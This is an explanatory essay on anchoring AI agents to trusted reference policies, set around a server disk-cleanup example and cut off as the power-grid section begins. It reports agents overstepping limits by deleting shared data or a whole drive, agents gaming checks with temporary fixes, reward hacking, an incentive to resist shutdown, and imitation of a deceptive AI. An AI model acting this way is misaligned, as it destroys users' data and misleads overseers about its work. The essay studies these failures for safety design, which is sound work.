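# Harmless and Useful Reference Policies for AI Agents

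## What is a reference policy, and why keep an agent close to one?

A reference policy is a way of acting that people already trust and that designers use as a fixed point of comparison when they train or select an AI system's behavior. Researchers also call it a base policy, a baseline or an anchor. The system may look for better ways to do its work, but it is either penalized for departing from the reference or limited to actions the reference might take. The technique became common in chatbots, whose developers used it to stop language models from drifting into nonsense during training on human ratings.

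The choice of reference is more serious for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, commands or machines and don't only write text. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a language model, which by itself only turns one text into another, sits inside an ordinary program called a harness. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes the next command. The loop stops when the model writes a reply with no command. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

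Suppose an agent can run shell commands on a server that several teams share, and someone asks it to free some space because the disk is nearly full. A careful administrator would list the largest directories, find out who owns them, delete build files that nobody has touched for months, and leave alone anything unfamiliar, though there are faster ways to free the space. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a nearly identical case. The user wants one project's stale files off a shared build machine, and the agent can either relocate those files or call a quicker "reclaim" tool that may delete a shared cache.

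### Why a score alone goes wrong

An agent is trained to maximize a proxy reward, a measurable score that only approximates what the designers want. For the disk task, the obvious proxy is the amount of free space at the end. This works well enough among the things administrators normally do, since more free space usually means a better job. But an agent would get the highest possible score by deleting the logs, the backups and everyone else's data, because deleting a gigabyte of somebody's only database raises the score as much as deleting a gigabyte of stale build files.

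In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The proxy is correlated with the goal over the range of typical behavior, but hard optimization pushes behavior out of that range. Mild optimization may give no warning, since the proxy can look sound until behavior leaves that range.

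*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a trained policy controlled a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The designers wanted short commutes and used average speed as a proxy, since the two go together when people drive normally. The trained cars blocked the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while the cars on the ramps stood still. Measured by the designers' real aim, the policy scored about 25 times worse than one modeled on human driving.

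Milder versions are common. *Incident-Arena* (2026) reports that in server-repair tasks, some agents passed the checks with a temporary recovery when the task called for a durable fix. The disk equivalent is emptying a log that fills up again by evening.

Designers can subtract points for deleted backups, but they can't list every kind of damage an agent might do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates this with a robot that earns reward only for carrying a box across a room, and so will knock over a vase in its path. A penalty for broken vases would not cover the other things the robot might damage. One alternative in the paper is to start from a policy already known to be safe, even if it is not very good, and improve it from there.

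A reference policy is appealing because an administrator's habits include many precautions that nobody wrote down, and an agent that stays close to those habits will take the same precautions without needing a list of them. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from this principle. It requires only that the trusted policy avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, so the policy may be slow or clumsy in other ways.

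### Three forms of anchoring

Anchoring means training or selecting behavior so that it stays close to a reference policy. The standard method in language-model training is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one policy's probabilities depart from another's: take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and average it over what the first policy does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective, which in the notation used here is to choose the policy π that maximizes

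$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where R̃ is the proxy reward, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the price of departing from it.

To illustrate the penalty with invented numbers, suppose the reference wipes the backups in one run out of 10,000, and wiping them frees 500 gigabytes more than tidying up does. A policy that always wiped them would sit about 9.2 nats from the reference, the natural logarithm of 10,000. If β is 10 gigabytes per nat, the penalty is 92 gigabytes against a gain of 500, so the agent wipes the backups. If β is 100, the penalty for always wiping is 920, which exceeds the gain. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the best policy under the formula is a tilted copy of the reference, with more weight on whatever scores well. With β at 100, the tilt still raises the chance of wiped backups from 0.01% to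 about 1.5%.

A reference policy rules out a behavior only if it gives that behavior a probability of exactly zero. The behaviors it gives a probability above zero are called its support, and no reward, however large, can make the agent choose a behavior outside that support.

A quantilizer works by selection and sets no price. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives a short account. Rank everything the reference might do by proxy reward, keep the best-scoring fraction q, and sample at random from what is left in proportion to the reference's own probabilities:

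$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans for the disk, one of which wipes the backups. That plan frees the most space and ranks first, so a system that maximizes the score picks it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws at random from the top 100 plans, so it picks that plan once in a hundred runs on average. That is ten times as often as the reference would, and no error in the score can raise that factor above ten. At q = 1 the quantilizer just imitates the reference, as the essay *when to use quantilization* notes, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary optimizer.

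Laidlaw and colleagues propose a penalty on the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. Their reason is that small changes add up over a long task. An agent that is slightly readier than the administrator to delete one more old log looks almost normal at every step, and after a month the server has no logs at all, a situation the administrator never produces. The penalty therefore applies to where the policy ends up as well as to its individual choices:

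$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here J is the average proxy reward over time, μ is the occupancy measure of each policy, and λ is the weight on the penalty. The chi-squared divergence χ² averages the ratio of the two occupancies, minus one, while KL averages the logarithm of the ratio. Chi-squared therefore gives a much larger penalty when a policy spends time in situations that are rare under the reference. If a policy spent all its time in a situation the reference meets one ten-thousandth of the time, the KL divergence would be 9.2 and the chi-squared divergence would be 9,999, or about 100 after taking the square root.

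They tested this on a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. With a KL penalty on single actions, the trained policy was no better for the patient than the reference policy (its true score was −73.4 thousand, against −72.6 thousand for the reference). The score improved to −47.6 thousand with the occupancy penalty and fell to −599 thousand with no penalty. For each method, these figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer can't see in practice. The occupancy penalty is harder to run because occupancy has to be estimated by training a second network, while a KL penalty needs only the probabilities that the two models already compute. The choice between penalizing single actions and penalizing occupancy matters once a task takes many steps, but not for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

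None of these methods improves the score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a bad proxy can do without repairing it, and notes that some recent large training runs omit it. Anchoring can also hold a model back. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had pushed cheating below the starting model's level, and a stronger KL penalty cancelled that gain and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. So the result depends heavily on which policy the agent is anchored to.

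### What changes between text and action

A chatbot's developers can tolerate a reference policy that produces a fair number of bad drafts, because a filter or a person can discard a bad draft before it reaches a reader and can do harm. The same holds for an agent that only proposes commands for the disk, since the administrator can strike out the bad ones. But if the harness runs the commands itself, a bad sample does its damage immediately.

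Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, describe the difference as one between two kinds of state. An agent's context, the text it has read and written, can always be cut back to an earlier point. The world can be rolled back only in part, and they sort actions by how far:

| Class of action | What undoing takes | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing, since nothing changed | Listing the largest directories |
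| Reversible | An exact inverse | Moving a folder to another disk, then back |
| Compensable | A repair that leaves some cost | Deleting a cache that takes hours to rebuild |
| Irreversible | No acceptable repair exists | Deleting the only copy of a database |

A better planner or a more capable model doesn't help with the last row after the fact.

Backups do not make every action reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for truly undoing an action. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change in the meantime. An agent that freed space by copying private files to a public site would fail the last condition however good the backups were. Restoring a snapshot can also erase work that a colleague did after the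 agent's mistake.

Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can call. They put 333 in the lowest class, which covers read-only calls, and 115 in the class that is hardest to undo. These ratings are drafts and not very reliable. When one of the two reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 stayed the same, and most of the others moved to a higher class. There is also little research on repair. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works on agents that keep memory and state over time, and even fewer had one that could undo an effect outside the system.

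The line between text and action is not always sharp. Some coding agents have a plan mode, in which they may read files but change nothing until someone approves the plan. This provides some of the safety of drafts. But the right command often depends on the output of the previous one, so people can seldom check a complete plan for a long task in advance. They also check less as they delegate more.

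### What a good reference would need

Two numbers describe a reference policy on a given task. The success rate, p, is the probability that it completes the task. The harm rate, h, is the probability that it causes a specified serious harm while doing so, such as permanent data loss.

Harm here means accidental damage during ordinary work, not misuse such as a user telling an agent to destroy a rival's files. For example, an agent asked to clear a project's cache wiped a developer's whole drive, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models on 186 tasks, each with a reasonable request, no attacker and at least one risky shortcut. Of the runs in which the agent neither failed nor refused unnecessarily, 68.3% ended in a safety violation. Because every task included a risky shortcut, that figure is weak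 evidence of how often agents do damage in ordinary use, but it does show that a user's good intentions offer little protection.

A low h is easy to get if p doesn't matter. The trouble is that an anchored agent has to find its successes among the things the reference might do. If the reference almost never frees the disk space, the agent must move a long way from it to be of any use, and the freedom to move that far also lets in behavior that the reference almost never shows because it is dangerous. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions are supposed to come from in the first place. There are six main candidates, and the question is whether any of them is both nearly harmless and useful enough:

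- The null policy takes no action, so it deletes nothing and frees nothing.
- A random policy picks its commands by chance.
- A scripted policy follows fixed rules that a programmer wrote, for example to delete temporary files older than thirty days.
- Human demonstrations are records of what trusted administrators did when they had the same job.
- An imitation model is a model trained to predict what human demonstrators would do next, including on servers that none of them ever saw.
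- An earlier AI model, one that people have already used and watched for a while, can serve as the reference for its successor.

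## How harmless must a reference policy be, given how useful it is?

How harmless a reference policy must be depends on how much an agent has to improve on it. This is easiest to work out for quantilizers, because they limit the increase in every behavior's probability to the same factor.

### The quantilizer guarantee

Since a quantilizer divides the probabilities it keeps by q, no behavior can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves this as a lemma, including the awkward case of an action that straddles the cutoff. The harm rate is the total probability of all the harmful behaviors, so the limit carries over to the sum:

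$$h_{\text{new}}=\sum_{a\ \text{harmful}}Q(a)\;\le\;\sum_{a\ \text{harmful}}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{q}=\frac{h}{q}$$

This argument requires only an estimate of h, not an accurate score or a list of harmful behaviors. It also applies to costs that vary in size. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's result, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most ten times the expected cost of its reference policy, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times.

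Actual harm may be well below the limit. The harm rate reaches h/q only if every harmful behavior scores in the top fraction. If harm is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at h. But with a score like free disk space, destructive plans tend to rank near the top.

The limit also covers indirect harm. One old objection to agents with modest aims is that they might achieve those aims by building a second agent with immodest ones. On the shared server, an agent could launch a cleanup program with instructions to free as much space as possible. MIRI points out that launching such a program is a behavior like any other for a quantilizer, so if the reference policy almost never does it, the quantilizer won't do it often.

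Taylor also proved that no method does better than quantilizing when designers know the reference's average hidden cost but not which behaviors carry it. Under any new policy, the whole cost could come from the behavior whose probability has risen by the largest factor, and the expected cost would then rise by the same factor. The only way to limit the worst case is therefore to cap that factor. Under a cap of 1/q, the highest-scoring policy is a quantilizer, which raises the probabilities of the best behaviors to the cap and drops the others.

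### The ratio of harm to success

Assume for now that the score ranks every successful run above every failed one. If the reference succeeds with probability p, its successes fill the top fraction p. A quantilizer with q > p includes some failures and succeeds with probability p/q. At q = p, it succeeds almost every time, and its harm rate can be as high as h/p.

This gives a direct answer to how harmless a reference must be. If H is the highest harm rate that people will accept per task, and they want near-certain success, then

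$$h\le p\,H$$

If H is one in 10,000, a reference policy that succeeds in 60% of runs must do harm in no more than 6 runs out of 100,000, and one that succeeds in 1% of runs must do harm in no more than one run in a million. Anyone who accepts a success rate s below one can divide the right-hand side by s, which relaxes the requirement a little.

The ratio h/p also arises without a quantilizer. Suppose an administrator reruns the reference policy until the job is done, and failed runs leave the disk unchanged. This takes 1/p runs on average, each with probability h of harm, so the administrator should expect h/p harms per finished job.

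The table applies the ratio to four possible references for the disk-space task. All the values of p and h are invented.

| Reference | p | h | h/p | Harm limit at near-certain success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null policy | 0 | 0 | Undefined | Success is impossible at any q |
| Random commands | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 100,000 | None, since the formula exceeds 1 |
| Cautious script | 0.2 | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 20,000 |
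| Human imitation | 0.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 1 in 1,000 |

A random policy has nearly as low a harm rate as human imitation, but it frees the disk properly only once in 100 million runs. Selecting strongly enough to find that run may also make harm up to 100 million times as likely. The null policy never causes harm, but it also never frees the disk, so there are no successful runs to select.

The script's ratio is 20 times better than the human imitation's, even though the script fails four times out of five. The script also doesn't need to reach certain success to be the better choice. With q at one third, it matches the imitation's 60% success rate and does harm in at most 3 runs out of 100,000, while the unmodified imitation does harm in 60.

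Here p is the chance that the reference succeeds on one particular task, over its own random choices, so the example supposes a script that picks some of its steps at random. A script that does the same thing every time either always clears a given disk or never does. It could still average 20% over many servers, but on the servers where it fails, every run would fail and there would be no successful run to select.

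The assumption about ranking is also optimistic. Real scores rank some failures among the successes, so a smaller q brings less success for the same possible rise in harm. If runs that wipe the disk score highest, every harmful run stays in the top fraction p, and the harm rate reaches its limit of h/p.

### What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

Because the KL penalty is the standard method for language models, it matters what a KL figure by itself can guarantee. Suppose a trained policy is at most K nats from its reference, counted over whole runs. Sort the runs into two groups, harmful and harmless, and ignore every other difference between them. Merging outcomes in this way can never increase KL divergence (a consequence of what mathematicians call the log sum inequality), so the two-group version is also at most K. If x is the new harm rate, then

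$$x\ln\frac{x}{h}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-h}\;\le\;K$$

The guarantee is the largest x that satisfies this. No tighter guarantee is possible without further information, because a policy can reach this x exactly by raising the probability of every harmful run by one factor and lowering the probability of every harmless run by another.

A quantilizer sits at most ln(1/q) nats from its reference, so the two kinds of limit can be compared at the same KL budget. For a reference that does harm once in 10,000 runs:

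| KL budget in nats | Highest harm rate under the KL limit | Highest harm rate for a quantilizer with that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 0.027% |
| 2 | 28% | 0.074% |
| 5 | 62% | 1.5% |

The gap arises because KL divergence averages the log of the probability ratio over what the new policy does. For example, an agent might delete somebody's database in 28% of its runs and behave like the reference in the other 72%. The harmful runs are 2,800 times as likely as under the reference, but the natural logarithm of 2,800 is only about 7.9. Weighted by 28%, that contributes 2.2 nats, and the slightly rarer normal runs lower the total to about 2. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) estimates that raising a behavior from a tiny probability r to a small probability α adds about α ln(α/r) nats.

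We can solve the formula for the harm rate the reference must have. Suppose people want at most one harm in 1,000 runs and allow 2 nats of KL divergence from the reference. With a quantilizer, the reference can do harm in about 1.35 of every 10,000 runs. With only the KL limit, its harm rate would have to be about 10⁻⁸⁷². No one could measure a rate that low, so in practice the reference would have to give the harmful behavior zero probability.

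An agent reaches these worst cases only if optimization uses the whole KL budget for harm, so a typical KL-trained model will do better. Kwa and colleagues worked out when optimization favors this. They write the proxy reward as true value plus error and ask how often very large errors occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but still much more common than in an exponential one. If rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a new policy can shift a probability of about c/t onto outcomes that score above t. The average reward then rises by about c, however large t is, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. The new policy can therefore score very high while being almost identical to the reference by KL and no more useful. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the KL penalty does raise true value, without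 limit in their model.

Their measurements were fairly reassuring about text. The rewards that one open reward model gave to 16,000 passages from a chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, and the best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would add 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The same need not hold for agents. In text, the odd sequences that score highest are long strings of junk that a chat model would almost never write, whereas a command that wipes a disk is a few characters long and appears in many manuals.

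Kwa and colleagues note that the heavy-tailed failure can't happen when the reward is bounded, as free space is by the size of the disk. But the two-group formula applies whether or not the reward is bounded, and it allows a harm rate of 28% at 2 nats.

### Setting the limit from recorded data

A designer could also cap the ratio of probabilities directly and use data to set the cap. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe policy and an untested optimized one. For each action, it takes the smaller of the optimized policy's probability and a fixed multiple of the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results to sum to one. Raising the multiple from very low to very high moves the result from the safe policy to the optimized one.

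To choose the multiple, they reuse records of the safe policy's actions. If the new policy would take a recorded action three times as often, that record counts three times in the estimate of the new policy's risk. The procedure starts with the safest multiple and raises it until the estimated risk, plus an allowance for a worst-case next action, would exceed the user's chosen level. Trying many policies and keeping the least cautious one that looked safe would be biased, because it favors policies whose estimated risk happens to be too low. Their theorem accounts for using the same data to choose the policy and estimate its risk.

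The method suits moderate risks better than rare disasters. The allowance has the same effect as adding one imaginary harmful run to the record, so for a risk of one in 10,000 the designers need roughly 10,000 recorded runs without harm before the method permits a departure from the safe policy. The guarantee also has a slack term, which depends on how much the chosen multiple changes when one record changes. If the multiple typically changes by 1%, the guaranteed harm rate is about 1%, however small a risk the user asked for.

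Prinster and colleagues ran their experiments well outside that range. On three data-selection tasks, the method kept constraint violations at a target of 20%. In a simulated version of biological sequence design, more than 80% of proposals broke the constraints without a limit, and a loose limit (above 60%) slightly improved the designs because fewer trials were wasted. A violation there meant a useless test sequence, which is much less serious than a lost database. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so the risk on one unusual server can be much higher than the guaranteed figure.

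### Long tasks and many tasks

An agent usually makes more than one choice to complete a task. If it applies a quantilizer to each command separately, the factors of 1/q multiply. With q = 0.5 at each of 20 steps, a sequence of commands can become 2²⁰ (just over a million) times as likely. For a reference with h at one in 10,000, that leaves no guarantee. The worst case requires the harmful run to look better than average at every step, which happens if the score is free space and the run deletes one more directory each time.

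To keep the harm rate over the whole 20-step task from rising more than tenfold, q would have to be about 0.89 at each step, so the quantilizer could discard only the worst 11% of commands each time. Ranking complete runs and applying q once is much better, because selecting the top half can at most double the harm rate, whether a run has 20 steps or 2,000. The penalty on occupancy measures described earlier also helps with drift that builds up over steps.

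KL divergence adds up over steps, while ratios multiply, so long tasks look safer than they are when measured in KL. Even 0.1 nats per step comes to 2 nats over 20 steps, and at that budget the harm rate could reach 28%.

Repetition matters as well. With a harm rate of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one harm in 10,000 independent tasks is

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{10{,}000}\approx 63\%$$

A company with a few hundred servers could complete 10,000 tasks in a year. If the quantilized policies in the invented example did harm as often as their limits allow, the chance of at least one harm over those tasks would be about 39% for the script and more than 99.99% for the human imitation. To keep that chance below 1%, the harm rate per task must be no more than about one in a million. By the h ≤ pH rule, h could then be at most 6 × 10⁻⁷ for the human imitation, a thousandth of its value in the example,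 and at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the script, a fiftieth of its value.

This calculation treats tasks as independent, but MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A comment on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* gives the example of stock trading, where correlations between days can add up to something worse than the limit for each day.

Harm can also build up when every run omits the same step. Suppose an administrator who clears a disk also checks, one time in 20, that last night's backup finished. The check takes a while and frees no space, so those runs score badly and a quantilizer discards them. This raises the chance of skipping the check in each run from 95% to 100%, well within any cap. But over 30 runs, the chance that nobody checks the backups rises from about 21% to 100%. The administrator's low harm rate depended on habits spread across many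 jobs, which a per-job limit doesn't protect.

### Choosing the best of N samples

Best-of-N sampling is a common practical method similar to the quantilizer. A program draws N candidates from the reference, scores each one and uses the highest-scoring one. The program doesn't need to estimate where the top fraction begins, and a comment under *explained simply quantilizers* recommends the method as simpler and almost as good.

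Its harm limit follows from a short argument. The chosen candidate can be harmful only if at least one of the N candidates is harmful, and the chance of that is at most N × h. The same factor applies to every single behavior. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-N produces a candidate y when no two candidates tie:

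$$\pi^{(N)}(y)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N\;\le\;N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. For y to win, all N draws must score no higher than y, and at least one must equal its score. The difference between F and F⁻ is the reference's probability of y. Raising both to the Nth power multiplies that difference by at most N, since neither number exceeds one, and this gives the inequality on the right.

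If the score identifies successes correctly, best-of-N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. In the invented example, the human imitation needs five draws to reach a 99% chance of success, and its harm limit is 0.3%. The script needs about 20 draws, and its limit is 0.02%. Both limits are three or four times looser than the quantilizer's because best-of-N always takes the top-scoring candidate, so it relies more on the extreme end of the score.

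As N grows, the gains also flatten out while the harm limit keeps rising. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of N candidates outscores a single draw from the reference at most N/(N+1) of the time. Going from 20 candidates to 100 raises that ceiling from 95% to 99% but multiplies the harm limit by five.

They also showed that ln N − (N − 1)/N, widely used as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N, is only an upper bound. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. For 20 candidates, the formula gives about 2 nats. At that KL budget, the two-group inequality allowed a harm rate of 28% from a reference with h at one in 10,000, but best-of-20 can't exceed 0.2%. So two policies at the same KL distance can have very different guaranteed limits on harm.

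None of this makes the score more reliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-N is open to reward hacking when the reward model is accurate only on typical samples, and proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of candidates that look atypical. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) cites earlier findings that output gets worse when N is too large. The N × h limit applies to rare serious harms, but it doesn't prevent a steady decline in ordinary quality, because mediocre behavior is already common in the reference.

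An agent that carries out 20 cleanups on a live server to compare them will already have done whatever damage any of them causes. It has to choose before it does anything irreversible, by comparing either written plans or runs on a copy of the server.

Both substitutes have gaps. As with plan mode, an agent can seldom write a complete plan in advance. A copy shows how much space each run frees, but may not show that a colleague needed one of the deleted folders, so the score still misses that harm. The harm limit still holds if runs on the copy are as likely to be harmful as runs of the reference on the real server. Quantilizers have the same problem, since in practice a program also has to draw candidates and rank them before it acts.

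### When the guarantee fails

The h/q limit covers one specified harm. Designers usually care about everything an agent does, including good effects that their score leaves out, and quantilizing is sometimes the wrong method for that aim. Carey, who also tested quantilizers on human play in simple simulated games, worked out the theory by dividing the true value of a behavior into U, the measured score, and I, everything unmeasured, good or bad. The demonstrations are adequate to degree k if the average of I under the reference is at least −k, which means that people rarely make the mistakes that the score doesn't penalize.

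The best guarantee then depends on how far the unmeasured part can go in each direction:

| Unmeasured part I | Method with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilize | Quantilizer's average U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Maximize U, or copy the reference | Maximum U − c, or the reference's average U − k |
| No limit either way | Copy the reference exactly | Reference's average U − k |

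When c is zero, the top row covers tasks where the score can omit damage but not benefits. Its limit is the h/q limit expressed as a cost. Suppose losing a database costs $1 million and the cautious script loses one in 100,000 runs, so k is $10 a task. If clearing the disk is worth $100, running the script alone is worth $10 a task on average ($20 from successes minus $10 of hidden cost). Quantilizing it at q = 0.2 is worth at least $50 a task, since success is nearly certain and the hidden cost is at most $50. With the human imitation, k is $600, so the task isn't worth giving to it at any q. These prices are also invented, but they show that whether to quantilize depends on the stakes as well as on h/p.

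If the unmeasured part can't fall below −c, the worst possible damage is already known. For example, when an agent works inside a disposable copy of a server, the worst outcome might be an hour spent rebuilding the copy. If that loss is tolerable, designers might as well maximize the score; otherwise, they should copy the reference. Carey shows that no quantilizer in between has a better guarantee than the better of those two options.

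If unmeasured losses and benefits have no limit, even a slight departure from the reference policy can be arbitrarily bad, because the adequacy condition restricts only an average. Under the reference policy, a huge unmeasured benefit from one behavior, such as the occasional backup check, may offset a huge unmeasured loss from another. A policy that makes the beneficial behavior even slightly less likely upsets that balance.

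Carey extends the warning to methods that maximize a weighted sum of score and resemblance to the demonstrations. If such a method always chooses the best action, and there are very many actions, the reference's probability for that action may be close to zero. The ratio of the method's probability to the reference's is then enormous, and so is the possible loss.

### Does a quantilizer add anything to its reference?

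Some researchers doubt that quantilizing is worth the effort. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that the natural way to get a trusted distribution is to train a model on what people do, and anyone who has such a model can sample from it directly. Quantilizing makes the model more capable only by making unlikely outputs more likely, and the guarantee weakens by the same factor.

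The exchange also takes a lot of computing power. Each halving of the candidates is one bit of selection, so keeping the best of about 1,000 draws gains about ten bits. The author suspects that the same computing power would help more if it were used to train a larger model for longer. A policy that imitates capable people may also, with very low probability, imitate something that isn't a person, such as a deceptive AI posing as an expert. Selecting harder for impressive results makes such an output more likely to turn up.

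Taylor's paper has a partial answer, called targeted impact. MIRI describes it as limiting a quantilizer's effects in one restricted domain without requiring low impact everywhere. The post's author could not see where the improvement comes from, because the paper's condition looked identical to the ordinary one.

A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than an agent trained to maximize a score, not safer than the model they sample from, in cases where the reference is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* defends them by Taylor's optimality theorem, and considers it more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy, which KL penalties already provide. Under the theorem, if designers know a safe policy and know only that the harm is never negative, no other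 method gets a higher score than quantilizing for the same worst-case harm.

Judging by the invented numbers, both sides are right, but about different tasks. If the reference already succeeds 60% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.6 needs fewer than two draws on average and raises the harm rate by at most two thirds. Those are small drawbacks for an improvement that sampling once from the reference can't provide. If the reference succeeds once in 100 million tries, a quantilizer would need about 100 million draws and offer no guarantee, so the objection holds completely.

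The commenter who defended quantilizers as safer than maximizers also thinks that the tradeoff between filtering and safety matters less than whether the training distribution was safe to begin with. The formulas support this, because any error in h changes their results by the same factor. If the human imitation causes harm ten times as often as its designers believe, the limit of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 100, and no choice of q corrects the mistake.

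## Can doing nothing, or acting at random, serve as the reference?

The null policy needs no training or behavioral checks. In the disk task, its harm rate is zero if harm means only deleting data, and under that definition it looks like the safest reference. If harm also includes an outage, the rate depends on how soon the disk fills up, since a database with no space left can't store new data.

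Every command lies outside the null policy's support, so an agent anchored to it can't do anything either. Mixing inaction at random with a more useful policy makes the reference look safer without making it a better anchor. Suppose a program draws a random number before each task, runs the human imitation from the invented example one time in 100, and otherwise does nothing. The harm rate falls from 6 in 10,000 to 6 in a million, but the success rate also falls, from 60% to 0.6%. The ratio h/p is therefore still one in 1,000, and an agent that has to finish the job must undo the whole reduction. Inaction improves the ratio only when the policy holds back in the right places, such as on a server it doesn't recognize.

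### Inaction as a baseline for side effects

Designers can also use the null policy in a way that avoids the problem of zero probabilities. Instead of comparing what the agent does with what the reference would do, they compare the resulting state of the world with the state that inaction would have produced. Researchers call this impact regularization. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals:

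$$\tilde R(s_t)-\lambda\,d(s_t,b_t)$$

Here s_t is the state at time t, b_t is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two states are, and λ is the weight on the penalty. One choice of d, relative reachability, penalizes an agent for reducing the number of states it can still reach. Moving a folder to another disk incurs a small penalty because the agent can move it back, while deleting the only copy of a database incurs a large one.

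One baseline, inaction from the starting state, is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the task began. The other, stepwise inaction, is the world as it would be if the agent did nothing now, and is recalculated at every step from the state the agent has just reached.

Using inaction from the starting state as the baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline. The agent can therefore take the vase off the belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back. On the server, an agent might clear the disk, collect the reward, and then fill the space with junk.

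Stepwise inaction removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to clean up. In another of their examples, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent incurs the full penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, so closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty. Some researchers have proposed keeping the starting-state baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, since its reward continues after the work is finished.

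Both baselines assume that inaction is safe, an assumption that fails when the agent controls something already moving. If an agent is driving a car on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash. The stepwise baseline is especially bad because its reference outcome is a new crash at every step. A penalty for departing from this baseline doesn't discourage crashing, and if the penalty counts changes in either direction, it also penalizes the steering that keeps the car on the road.

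The starting-state baseline works for a car that begins in a garage, because the car stays parked if the agent does nothing, but it fails if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed. Experts can sometimes write a safe default by hand, such as a routine that brings a driverless car to a controlled stop, but Lindner and colleagues regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

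They also describe a difficulty that arises even when inaction is safe. In some environments, small actions have large and unpredictable effects, so almost anything the agent does takes the world far from the baseline. A large λ then stops the agent from acting at all, while a small λ lets it act but may also allow real damage, because the penalty treats harmful and harmless changes alike. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts consequences in more detail, since it foresees more of the differences its actions will make.

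### Doing nothing on a power grid

Simulated power grids are a good test of the highway argument, because many studies have measured how long a grid keeps running when an agent does nothing. Most of them use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator described in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021). A grid consists of substations joined by power lines. Supply and demand change every five minutes, and at each step the agent may rewire a substation, switch a line on or off, adjust the generators, or do nothing. If a line carries too much current for too long, it disconnects automatically. Its current then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. The run ends when the grid no longer meets all demand.

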